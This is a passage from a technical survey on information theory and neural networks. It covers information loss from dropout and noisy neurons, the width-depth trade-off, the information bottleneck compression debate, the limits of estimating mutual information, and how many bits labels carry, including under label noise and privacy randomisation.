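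The loss for a particular signal can be far larger. If only one neuron carries the signal, dropout at δ = 0.5 erases it half the time, regardless of the layer's width. If two neurons both carry it, it survives 75% of the time, and with five it survives 97% of the time. If ten neurons each carry a separate fair bit as +1 or −1, dropout destroys an average of five of the ten bits, although the layer's η is 0.999.

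Dropout removes more information from neurons that use zero as a signal. If a ReLU neuron is on for half the pictures, its on/off state carries 1 bit. With a dropout rate of 0.5, only 0.31 bits remain, because a zero can mean either that the neuron was off or that dropout silenced it. If the two kinds of zero could be told apart, 0.5 bits would remain.

A more precise bound must account for how many neurons carry each piece of information. For a layer of independent noisy neurons, the information that survives is at most the average amount carried by a random subset that includes each neuron with probability η₁. Polyanskiy and Wu derive this by comparing noisy channels with erasure channels. A channel with coefficient η₁ never conveys more about any U than an erasure channel that lets through a fraction η₁ of its inputs. Vandenbroucque and colleagues extend the bound to the Rényi divergences,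 a family that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example with ten separate bits, the bound correctly allows only five bits to survive. But using it requires knowing how much information every subset of neurons carries, whereas computing η requires only the noise level and the width.

He and colleagues also analyse DropConnect, which removes individual connections between neurons rather than whole neurons. If each connection drops out with probability δ, and a layer of d neurons feeds one of d′ neurons, then

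η ≤ 1 − δ^(d·d′).

For two layers of ten neurons and δ = 0.5, this coefficient differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁰, so it is even less informative than the one for dropout. One reason is that each neuron has ten connections to the next layer, and DropConnect drops all ten together only 0.1% of the time. The bound covers only the dropped connections, though, and the next layer may lose more information when it adds up the incoming signals.

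Width has a similar effect with Gaussian noise. If d neurons have outputs between −M and M and independent noise with standard deviation s, the two most distant outputs are 2M√d apart, and Dobrushin's coefficient is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies within M√d/s of zero. He et al. give the same formula but divide M√d/s by √2. Their version holds for sigmoid outputs, which are never negative, but is too low for tanh outputs, which can take either sign. With ten tanh neurons and noise of standard deviation 1, the corrected coefficient is 0.998. The overlap between the noisy versions of the two most distant outputs gives a lower limit of 0.993, so the true η is close to 1 if the layer can produce both extremes.

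He et al. use these coefficients, which they describe as worst-case, to tighten bounds on the generalization gap. They suggest that some knowledge of the input distribution might allow smaller coefficients.

### Width, depth and noisy binary neurons

Noise in every neuron also changes which network shapes work best. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, study networks in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and then flips this output with probability δ. The flips are independent, and connections run only between neighbouring layers. For a layer with d neurons, they prove that

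η ≤ 1 − (4δ(1 − δ))^d,

which is again the limit for parallel channels, here with η₁ = (1 − 2δ)². The bound for the whole network is the product of these limits over its layers. With five layers and a flip rate of 0.1, the network can preserve at most 11% of the information if each layer has one neuron, 50% with two neurons per layer, 79% with three and 97% with five.

These are upper limits, but simple repetition gives much of the benefit. Suppose each layer has three neurons, and each neuron computes the majority value of the previous layer's outputs before its own noise acts. After five layers, the outputs carry 0.46 bits about the original bit, compared with 0.079 for a single neuron per layer. Their majority value matches the original bit 87% of the time, compared with 66% for the single neuron.

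The number of layers a bit can survive grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. Zhou and colleagues calculate this for a computer memory that stores one bit in several noisy cells and regularly resets them all to the majority value, as the repeating network does. At a flip rate of 0.1, the majority is right at least 80% of the time for up to 2 layers with one neuron each, 8 layers with three, 29 with five and 286 with nine. No other scheme can make survival time grow faster than exponentially, since the upper bound is also exponential in the width, with an exponent twice as large.

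Depth has the opposite effect. Every extra layer multiplies the bound by another factor below 1, so a deeper network needs more neurons in each layer to deliver the same information. Fano's inequality gives the amount it has to deliver. To compute a yes-or-no function with an error rate of at most p, the output must carry at least 1 − h(p) bits about an input bit on which the answer depends. Zhou and colleagues combine this with the product bound to find a minimum number of neurons. The product is largest when all hidden layers have the same width, so they can calculate the minimum for that case and apply it to every other arrangement. With a flip rate of 0.1 and an allowed error rate of 20%, a network needs at least 7 hidden neurons if it has five layers, 22 if it has ten and 59 if it has twenty. (The single output neuron counts as the last layer.)

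Without noise, deeper networks usually need fewer neurons, because some functions require enormous numbers of them in a shallow network. One such function is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1. Zhou and colleagues use the example of the parity of 500 million bits, with a flip rate of 0.37 and an allowed error rate of 40%. The table shows the minimum numbers of neurons given by their two formulas.

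| Layers | Minimum to compute parity without noise | Minimum to withstand the noise | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,812 | 10 | 15,812 |
| 3 | 126 | 32 | 126 |
| 4 | 26 | 62 | 62 |
| 5 | 12 | 96 | 96 |
| 6 | 7 | 134 | 134 |

A network has to meet both requirements, and four layers give the lowest combined minimum, 62 neurons. With fewer layers, the difficulty of computing parity determines the minimum, and with more layers the noise does. Without noise, the minimum for a network of up to six layers would be 7 neurons.

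The two columns are lower bounds, so there may well be no network of 62 neurons that computes this parity at the required error rate. Zhou and colleagues point out that the real optimum may also be at a different depth. The argument does establish that depth has a drawback in noisy networks that it does not have in noiseless ones, and that this drawback eventually outweighs the benefits.

Redundancy also works less well when neurons fail together, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that corrupts every copy of a signal. Zhou and colleagues consider a layer whose neurons flip independently but also occasionally all flip at once. If these joint flips are rare, the upper limit on the surviving information is lower than for independent noise with the same flip rate per neuron.

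### Noise during training and noise in use

These losses affect the predictions only if the noise is still present when the network is in use. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. Each layer then computes a fixed function, and He and colleagues note that the contraction coefficient η of a deterministic layer is 1. This holds for every deterministic layer whose output is not constant, however much information it discards. For example, a layer that reduces a picture to a single bit has an η of 1, because all the information about that bit gets through. For an ordinary digital network at prediction time, the strong inequality therefore gives no tighter limit than the data processing inequality.

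Analogue hardware, by contrast, has intrinsically noisy components, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and nobody can switch that noise off. So the limits on width and depth apply to every prediction the network makes.

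## Deterministic layers and the attempt to measure what is lost

An ordinary digital network adds no noise when it makes a prediction, but its layers still discard detail. This loss is hard to measure by comparing I(X;T) from layer to layer, because in a network without noise I(X;T) is usually either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights. Researchers have therefore disagreed about what their estimates of I(X;T) measure.

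### Infinite and constant information

Suppose the input X is a real number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and a neuron outputs T = X/2. Each further binary digit of T gives another bit of information about X, and the digits never end, so I(X;T) is infinite. The same holds for T = tanh(X), because tanh is invertible.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that, with certain activation functions, I(X;T) is infinite in every layer of a deterministic network with continuous inputs for almost every choice of weights. These include functions that increase smoothly everywhere, such as tanh and sigmoid, and also leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Even a layer with one neuron has infinite information about a picture with thousands of continuous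 pixel values, because arbitrarily small differences in its output can encode details of the picture.

The ordinary ReLU can be an exception because it maps all negative numbers to zero. The information is finite if a layer's output takes only a few separate values, but infinite if the output also covers a continuous range of positive values.

Real datasets are finite, which causes a different problem. Suppose we treat 10,000 test pictures as the only possible inputs, all equally likely, so that X has log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of entropy. As long as no two pictures produce exactly the same output, T identifies the picture, and I(X;T) is 13.3 bits. Changing the weights changes I(X;T) only if it makes two outputs coincide or separates two that coincided. Amjad and Geiger point out that the gradient of I(X;T) is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. T's information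 about the label is constant too, because each picture determines its label.

The data processing inequality holds in all these cases, but only as ∞ ≥ ∞ or 13.3 ≥ 13.3, so it does not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

### Rounding and added noise

There are two common ways to get a finite number that varies. One is binning, which divides each neuron's range into intervals and records only which interval the output falls in. The other is to add random noise to the output before calculating the information. Both answers depend on a choice that the researcher makes. A neuron whose output is spread evenly between −1 and 1 carries 4.9 bits with 30 bins and 8.2 bits with 300. If the output has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the information is

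½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²),

which is 3.3 bits at σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at σ = 0.01. Finer bins and weaker noise increase the result without limit.

Computers round numbers very finely. Single precision corresponds to roughly 2³² bins per neuron, according to Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. When they used the computer's own precision to measure information in a small network with 4,096 possible inputs, the information in most layers stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training.

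Coarser bins and added noise also make the result depend on the scale of a layer's values. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with two-layer networks in which each layer only multiplies its input by a constant. Suppose X has a standard deviation of 1. The first network multiplies X by 0.1 and then by 10, while the second multiplies it by 1 in both layers. Both networks output X, so they make identical predictions. With noise of σ = 0.1, however, the first layer carries 0.5 bits about X in the first network and 3.3 bits in the second.

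In the first network, the second layer appears to have 3.3 bits of information about the input, although the first layer has only 0.5. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the noise is added only in the analysis and the second layer receives the first layer's exact output. The inequality would apply to the noisy quantities only if the noise passed through the network along with the signal.

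### The dispute over compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used binning to track the information in a network's layers during training. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 bits, which stood for points on a sphere, and the label was a yes-or-no property unaffected by rotating the sphere. They trained 50 tanh networks from different random starting weights, with layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and sorted each neuron's outputs into 30 bins. For the first few hundred epochs, the layers' information about the label rose. Over the next thousands of epochs, their information about the input fell. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this phase compression and believed it was largely responsible for the networks' success on new inputs.

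They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. After about 350 epochs, the average weight change became small compared with its variation from batch to batch. They argued that the weights then drifted almost at random among values that kept the training error low, and that this drift removed irrelevant detail from the layers. This explanation also suggested a benefit of depth, because several small compression steps should take less time than one large one. In their experiments, a network with six hidden layers captured all the relevant information within 400 epochs, while one with a single hidden layer had not done so after 10,000.

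Saxe and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. With ReLU, the information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression in the ReLU layers. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where they measured information by adding noise instead of using bins.

A single neuron shows why. Suppose X has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the neuron multiplies it by a weight w and applies its activation function. The output is then divided into bins of width 1/15, so tanh, which ranges from -1 to 1, has 30 bins.

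| Weight w | Binned information with tanh, bits | Binned information with ReLU, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The true information is infinite in every row. For tanh, a small weight keeps all outputs near zero, where they share a few bins. A weight of 1 spreads them over the whole range, and a large weight pushes nearly all of them into the two outermost bins, so the binned output reveals little more than the sign of X. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive outputs over more bins. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a tanh network moves down the table. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins more closely near −1 and 1, the compression disappeared from most layers of the tanh network.

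They also tested whether randomness in training causes the compression. Full-batch gradient descent removes that randomness by computing each weight change from the whole training sample, and the tanh networks still compressed just as much. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because it mixes the two chains. Random drift makes the weights uncertain from one training run to another, whereas H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input when the weights are fixed. High uncertainty about the weights therefore does not imply a high H(X|T).

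Networks can still discard some information about their inputs. In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on inputs of 100 numbers each, of which only 30 affected the label. With added noise, the layer's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input kept rising. The network discarded irrelevant detail while learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

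Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had themselves recommended adding a little noise, so that mutual information would reflect how complex a rule is. Saxe and colleagues accept that binned information can serve as a measure of a representation's complexity. Their objection is that the bins are not part of the network, so it is unclear why its performance should depend on them. (Whether compression helps a network on new inputs is a separate question, which involves the training chain.)

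### Networks with noise of their own

One way to avoid arbitrary bins is to study networks that are actually noisy. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during training and use. This makes I(X;T) finite, and the data processing inequality applies to it in full. Moderate noise did little harm to accuracy. A network for MNIST digits made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

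Their simplest example has one tanh neuron and four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last belongs to the second class. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. At first the weight is zero, so all four inputs produce the same output and the neuron carries no information. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart. If the inputs are equally likely, four distinct outputs carry 2 bits. Later, tanh squeezes the three outputs of the first class together near −1. As they form a cluster, the information falls to 1.5 bits once two of them have merged and to 0.81 bits once all three have.

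Goldfeld and colleagues found the same connection in a noisy version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, which reached 97% accuracy on test inputs. In its fifth layer, the information began to fall around epoch 80, when the representations started to cluster. They then trained the network with a constraint on the weights that kept most neurons away from the extremes of tanh. The clusters did not form, the compression almost disappeared, and accuracy was 98%.

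The connection depends on the noise level. With stronger noise, inputs of the same class are already indistinguishable before they cluster, so clustering removes no further information. The only visible effect of training is then that the classes move apart, which increases I(X;T).

These results also clarify what the earlier experiments measured. In a deterministic network, binned information is low when many inputs share a few bins, so it roughly measures clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed a real change in their networks, but mutual information could not have fallen as their graphs showed. Binning fails even as a measure of clustering when layers are wide. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in a deterministic MNIST network, and the binned information still stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits throughout training. A layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible bin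 patterns, far more than it needs to give each of 10,000 pictures its own. The distances between representations did reveal clusters in the later layers.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, respond to the dispute by replacing the complexity term. Let the input consist of N features, and write X_i for one feature and X_(−i) for all the others. Instead of I(X;T), they use

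(1/2N) Σ [I(X_i;Q) + I(X_(−i);Q)],

where Q is the network's prediction, reweighted to emphasise the cases in which it agrees with the label. This term is low when the features are informative only in combination. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits and the network always predicts correctly. If the label is the first bit, the new term is 0.5 bits. If the label records whether the two bits differ, the term is zero, because neither bit alone helps to predict it. The prediction's ordinary mutual information with the input is 1 bit in both cases.

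With the new term, Westphal and colleagues observed compression for all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, while the original term showed it only for tanh. They also observed it in larger image networks. They still relied mainly on binning, although they repeated the experiments with another estimator. More fundamentally, the new term, unlike the original, does not include the hidden layers. Its fall shows that predictions come to depend more on combinations of features, but it does not measure how much input detail any layer retains.

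### Information and class clusters in finished networks

Goldfeld and colleagues followed individual networks through training. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) instead compared about 500 finished models to test whether those with less information about the input also had tighter class clusters. The models covered eight architectures and five datasets, four of pictures and one of news articles.

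Such a comparison requires I(X;T) to be finite. Ordinary dropout does not make it finite for continuous inputs, because the neurons that survive pass on their exact values. Continuous dropout multiplies each neuron's output by a random number, typically from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1. This noise shrinks with the output, so it could still fail to keep the information finite when the output is close to zero. Adilova and colleagues prove that the information is finite for any network of finite size whose activation functions are analytic, which means very smooth, as tanh and sigmoid are. The inputs must come from a bounded region and have a bounded probability density. Earlier work had already shown that the information is finite for ReLU networks.

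The main step of the proof is to show that the average of log(1/|f(X)|) is finite, where f(X) is the output before the noise. This logarithm grows without limit as the output approaches zero, but analytic functions cannot stay too close to zero over a large region. For example, if f(x) = x and X is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of ln(1/X) is 1. By the data processing inequality, every layer after the dropout layer also has finite information about the input.

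Another advantage of multiplicative noise is that it scales with a layer's outputs. If the outputs all double, so does the noise, and the information stays the same, whereas with added noise it would change. The result still describes the network with dropout switched on, which is how Adilova and colleagues measured it. Without dropout, I(X;T) is generally infinite again.

As their measure of clustering they used a statistic from research on neural collapse. In many well-trained classifiers, the representations of each class contract towards a single point in the last hidden layer, and these points spread out evenly. For c classes, with centres μ_i and with Var_i the average squared distance of class i's representations from their centre, the statistic is

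NC = (1/(c(c−1))) Σ (Var_i + Var_j) / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. A small value means tight, well-separated clusters.

About half of the experimental set-ups used continuous dropout, with an extra term in the training loss that encouraged or discouraged clustering. The others used the conditional entropy bottleneck, a training method in which the network learns how much Gaussian noise to add for each input. Its loss is I(X;T|Y), the information the representation T carries about the input X beyond what the label Y provides, plus β times the usual classification loss.

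Adilova and colleagues found that models with tighter clusters (a lower NC) tended to have more information about their inputs (a higher I(X;T)). The rank correlation between I(X;T) and NC was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data in the bottleneck models, and −0.46 on training data in the dropout models.

For example, suppose one neuron's outputs for a class have a Gaussian spread of standard deviation s before noise, and the noise has standard deviation σ. With s = 1 and σ = 1, the neuron carries 0.5 bits about which member of the class it received. With s = 0.1 and σ = 0.001, the cluster is far tighter, but the neuron carries 6.6 bits. Tight clusters or strong noise can lower the information, but only tight clusters reduce NC.

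This also reconciles the result with that of Goldfeld and colleagues, who kept the noise fixed, so clustering was the main way the information could fall. In the bottleneck models, the noise changes along with the clusters. Raising β makes the network reduce its noise, which increases the information. It also improves classification, which tends to tighten the clusters. This design may explain much of the strong negative correlation in the bottleneck models.

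The correlations were less consistent in the dropout models, where the noise setting was fixed. They were −0.54 for models that underfitted, 0.27 for those that fitted normally and 0.37 for those that overfitted. Adilova and colleagues suggest that how well a model generalizes may influence both quantities, but they leave this for later work. The evidence shows that neither a low I(X;T) nor tight clusters is a reliable sign of the other.

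They also warn that their conclusions depend on the estimators. For the dropout models, they used one proposed in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018). It estimates H(T) and H(T|X) separately by fitting a probability model for each. Both estimates tend to be too high, so their difference can be too high or too low.

### How much information a finite sample can certify

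McAllester and Stratos proposed this estimator without a guarantee because they had proved that no method can guarantee much. Suppose a method takes N samples of two variables and outputs a number of nats that, with at least 99% probability, is no higher than their true mutual information. Suppose also that this holds for every possible distribution. Then for N of at least 50, and whatever the true distribution is, the method's output is at most

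2 ln N + 5

with at least 96% probability. That is 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying all 784 bits that a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels can contain would take more than 10¹¹⁶ samples.

The reason is related to the birthday paradox. Suppose 10,000 samples of a variable are all different. The variable may have vastly many possible values, but it may also have only 5 billion equally likely ones, in which case 10,000 samples would still all differ 99% of the time. With 5 billion values, its entropy is 32.2 bits, and its mutual information with anything else cannot be higher. A method that certified more than 32.2 bits whenever it received 10,000 different values would therefore be wrong about this variable nearly every time.

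The theorem does not rule out accurate estimates when something is known about the distribution. Goldfeld and colleagues could run their networks as often as they liked and knew exactly what noise they had added, so they could prove an error bound for their estimator. The number of samples the estimator needs still grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. For one of their graphs, the bound required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

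Information about labels is much easier to certify because it is small. A label with ten classes has at most 3.32 bits, well below the limit for even 50 samples. The theorem mainly affects I(X;T), which was several orders of magnitude larger than the information about the label in the dropout models of Adilova and colleagues.

### Recovering each layer's own input

A more modest approach is to try to reconstruct what a layer received from what it produced. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All nine are convolutional, which means that each layer applies the same set of filters to one small patch of its input after another. For every layer, Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 photographs, recorded the layer's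 output for it, and fitted a linear decoder that predicts the patch from the output. They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other photographs and calculated

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches).

An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always predicting the average patch.

The patches come from the layer's own input, which is the photograph only for the first layer. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² declined with depth in seven of the nine networks, from near 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.4. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last. A value of 0.3 in a late layer does not mean that the network has lost 70% of the photograph by that point. Earlier layers may already have discarded much of it,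 and because neighbouring patches overlap, the outputs for other patches may contain information missing from the output for one patch.

R² does not measure mutual information either. If a number with a standard Gaussian distribution passes through a ReLU, the mutual information between input and output is infinite, because the ReLU leaves every positive value unchanged. Yet the best linear decoder reaches an R² of 0.73, and the best decoder of any kind reaches 0.82, because no decoder can recover the negative values. Spiridonov and colleagues compare their measure to usable information, which depends on which predictors are allowed. When a layer had to compress its input, larger decoders recovered more, so the linear figures are lower bounds on what can be recovered.

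Depth mattered less than how much a layer compresses its input. A ResNet50 layer with 128 filters, for example, turns a patch of 1,152 numbers into 128, a ratio of 9 to 1. But the numbers in a patch often vary together, so Spiridonov and colleagues counted the independent directions that account for 98% of the variance between patches. They divided this count by the number of filters and called the result effective compression. Comparing four ResNet50 layers with the same 9-to-1 ratio shows why this measure is useful.

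| Layer | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Layers with an effective compression below 1 had an R² close to 1 at any depth. Across the networks with enough layers to analyse, the rank correlation between effective compression and R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91.

Training a layer's weights had a smaller and less consistent effect. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones, gave the layer the same patches and fitted a new decoder. They did this for the nine networks and for four more trained on the smaller image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 10 of the 13 networks, trained weights preserved less of the input on average than random ones, but the average difference in R² was below 0.05 in every network except AlexNet, where it was 0.10. Larger differences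 partly cancel out in these averages. In SqueezeNet, trained weights raised R² by 0.17 in one type of layer and lowered it by 0.13 in another.

The CIFAR networks also show how much the result depends on a layer's inputs. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two versions was almost the same with random weights, so it came from the layers' inputs rather than the trained weights. The earlier layers of the 10-class network had probably already reduced the pictures to fewer directions of variation, leaving little information for the last layer to lose.

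## How many bits a labelled sample carries about the rule to be learned

A network's weights determine what its layers keep, and the weights themselves come from a finite labelled sample. In the training chain θ → S → W, the data processing inequality limits how much the weights can contain about θ, the rule that links inputs to labels:

I(θ;W) ≤ I(θ;S).

Once the rule is fixed, the n examples in the sample are independent draws. Together they therefore convey at most the sum of what each would convey by itself:

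I(θ;S) ≤ Σ I(θ;X_i,Y_i).

A set of labelled examples usually carries less information about the rule than the sum of what each example would carry alone, because later examples partly repeat the information in earlier ones. Training for more epochs or with a larger network may extract more of this information, but it cannot increase the total that the examples contain.

### Counting label bits

Suppose the inputs by themselves contain no information about the rule, as when someone draws pictures at random and only then labels them by an unknown criterion. All the information about θ then comes from the labels. A label with K possible classes has at most log₂ K bits of entropy, so

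I(θ;S) ≤ n log₂ K.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled training pictures in ten classes. Each label carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so all the labels together carry at most about 166,000 bits. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, which takes 24,576 bits to store without compression. The labels therefore hold fewer bits than seven uncompressed pictures, while all 50,000 pictures take up 1.2 billion bits.

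A network's weights usually take up far more space than its training labels. A million 32-bit weights take up 32 million bits, but the CIFAR-10 labels can supply at most 166,000 bits of information about the rule. The remaining bits can reflect the random starting weights, the order of the batches and details of the training pictures.

A trained classifier can still contain more knowledge than its labels supplied. Convolutional layers, for example, apply the same filters across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. The way designers initialise the weights also makes training favour some rules over others. In the formula, this knowledge is part of the prior distribution of θ, so it narrows the candidates before training uses any labels. Pretraining adds information from another sample. The ImageNet version most often used for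 pretraining has about 1.28 million labels in 1,000 classes, which carry up to 12.8 million bits, 77 times as many as CIFAR-10's labels.

Unlabelled pictures can help too, if their distribution depends on the rule. The chain rule then gives

I(θ;S) = I(θ;X₁,…,X_n) + I(θ;Y₁,…,Y_n|X₁,…,X_n),

and the label count limits only the second term. In an extreme case, the pictures of each class form a separate cluster, and the learner knows that they do. After enough unlabelled pictures, the only remaining question is which of the ten names belongs to which cluster. That takes log₂ 10! = 21.8 bits, and nine labels from nine different clusters are enough to settle it.

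### How many labels it takes to pick a rule

Fano's inequality turns the label count into a minimum sample size. Suppose the rule is one of M equally likely candidates, and let p be the probability that training picks the wrong one. The simpler version of Fano's inequality requires the weights to carry at least (1 − p) log₂ M − 1 bits about the rule. Since n labels supply at most n log₂ K bits,

n ≥ ((1 − p) log₂ M − 1) / log₂ K.

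Suppose there are 2²⁰ candidate rules (about a million), the labels are binary, and the allowed error probability is 10%. Each label carries at most one bit, so the simplified version of Fano's inequality requires at least 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 labels. The full version requires about 17.5 bits, and so at least 18 labels.

When labels are never wrong, direct counting gives a stronger limit than Fano's inequality. For given inputs, 18 binary labels have 2¹⁸ possible patterns, and a training procedure can do no better than assign one rule to each pattern, so it would pick the right one of 2²⁰ candidate rules at most a quarter of the time. A success rate of 90% requires 20 labels, which are enough if someone can choose inputs that halve the remaining candidates each time. Random inputs need only slightly more labels when every two candidates disagree on half of all inputs. After 24 labels, an average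 of 2²⁰/2²⁴ ≈ 0.06 wrong candidates still fit the sample, so the chance of picking a wrong one is at most about 6%. Fano's inequality also covers noisy labels, where counting patterns no longer works.

A learner that picks the wrong rule may still predict well, because two rules can agree on 99% of inputs. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) presents a standard solution by Yang and Barron, which considers only candidate rules whose predictions differ by some minimum amount. Sufficiently accurate predictions would then identify the correct candidate, so if the sample contains too few bits to identify it, no learner can predict that accurately for every candidate. A lower bound on the number of labels needed to identify the rule is therefore also a lower bound on the number needed to predict well.

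### Wrong labels

If annotators give the wrong binary label at random with probability δ, each label has passed through a binary symmetric channel. It then carries at most 1 − h(δ) bits about the rule, where h is the same coin entropy as in Fano's inequality. With 20% of labels wrong, the maximum is 0.278 bits, and the minimum sample size in the example rises from 17 to about 61. (With the full version of Fano's inequality, it rises from 18 to 64.)

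Many labels carry much less than 1 bit even when they are correct. Whether a patient recovers, for example, may depend only slightly on anything in the patient's scan. For such labels, the contraction coefficient of the channel gives a better estimate of the damage. If S̃ is the sample with noisy labels, and the inputs alone contain no information about the rule, then

I(θ;S̃) ≤ (1 − 2δ)² Σ I(θ;X_i,Y_i).

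At δ = 0.2, each label keeps at most 36% of its information, so the lower bound on the sample size rises by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Labels that carry a full bit lose a larger share, so the factor for them is 3.6.

| Wrong labels | Most bits per label | Minimum labels for 2²⁰ rules, about | Factor for weakly informative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 32 | 1.6 |
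| 20% | 0.278 | 61 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 143 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 585 | 25 |

The same calculation works for more classes. If 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, each label would carry at most 1.97 bits, and the whole set would carry at most about 98,000 bits instead of 166,000.

Some training methods correct for label noise by using the known error rates to adjust the loss. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) points out that the noise reduces the information in each example before correction begins, which sets a minimum difficulty for every method. Correction is a processing step, so by the data processing inequality it cannot restore the lost bits. It can still stop a classifier from learning the errors as part of the rule.

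### Labels randomised for privacy

Sometimes people add label noise on purpose. In a survey about a medical condition, each participant might randomise their answer before sending it, so that nobody can be sure of the original. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) describes accidental noise and privacy randomisation as the same kind of channel. It notes that the ordinary data processing inequality shows only that neither can make learning easier, whereas the strong version allows channels to be compared. Rahmani, Yassaee and Aref (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Distributed Covariance Matrix Estimation*, explain that proofs based on Fano's inequality often use contraction for this reason, under both communication and privacy constraints.

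The usual privacy requirement, local differential privacy, has a parameter ε. Changing a participant's true label may change the probability of any message they send by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. With two classes, participants can meet this requirement by flipping their label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The contraction coefficient is then

η = ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))².

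A limit of e^ε = 4 gives the 20% flip rate of the earlier example, with η = 0.36. When ε is small, η is close to ε²/4, so halving ε roughly quadruples the lower bound on the number of labels. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions*, note that this rapid growth is probably why many practical systems use large values of ε, which protect users only weakly.

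With more classes, the best way to randomise is less obvious. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy*, settled how the cost grows for convex problems, in which the loss has no separate local minima for training to get stuck in. The inputs are public and only the K-class labels are private. For a sufficiently large sample, privacy multiplies the number of labels needed to reach a given loss by about

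max{K e^ε/(e^ε − 1)², 1},

ignoring constant factors. At ε = 1, this is 9 for ten classes and 921 for 1,000 classes. The guarantee for an earlier method, in which participants report a single randomised label, gives factors of 34 and about 339,000.

In the new method, each participant sends a set of labels that includes the true label with probability ½ and each other label with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 27% at ε = 1. The training algorithm combines the weight changes computed for all K labels, in proportions that give the correct change on average. Chua and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this one by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the analyst can question participants repeatedly. Their proof uses a result by Acharya and colleagues, whose technique Rahmani and colleagues describe as a variant of the strong data processing inequality.

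Once ε reaches ln K, or about 2.3 for ten classes, privacy no longer changes how the required sample size grows. The guarantee for the new method assumes a convex problem, so it does not automatically apply to training a neural network. Randomising the labels also does not protect anything that the public inputs already reveal. If a picture determines its label, anyone who has the picture and knows the rule can work out the label.

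Grosse and colleagues show that privacy can require fewer samples under a different definition. Their definition limits how much a message can improve an adversary's chance of guessing something about the participant, and they assume that every possible value has probability at least c. For a yes-or-no answer with c = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, their contraction bound implies that telling two distributions of the answer apart takes about a quarter as many samples as the corresponding bound implies for local differential privacy, again ignoring constant factors.

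For ε above 0.92 in this example, participants can send their true answers, so no information is lost. If an answer has a probability of at least 40%, learning the truth improves an adversary's chance of guessing it correctly by a factor of at most 2.5, which is about e^0.92. Avoiding the loss therefore depends on accepting a weaker privacy guarantee, under which a message may reveal the answer completely.

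### Why each further example adds less

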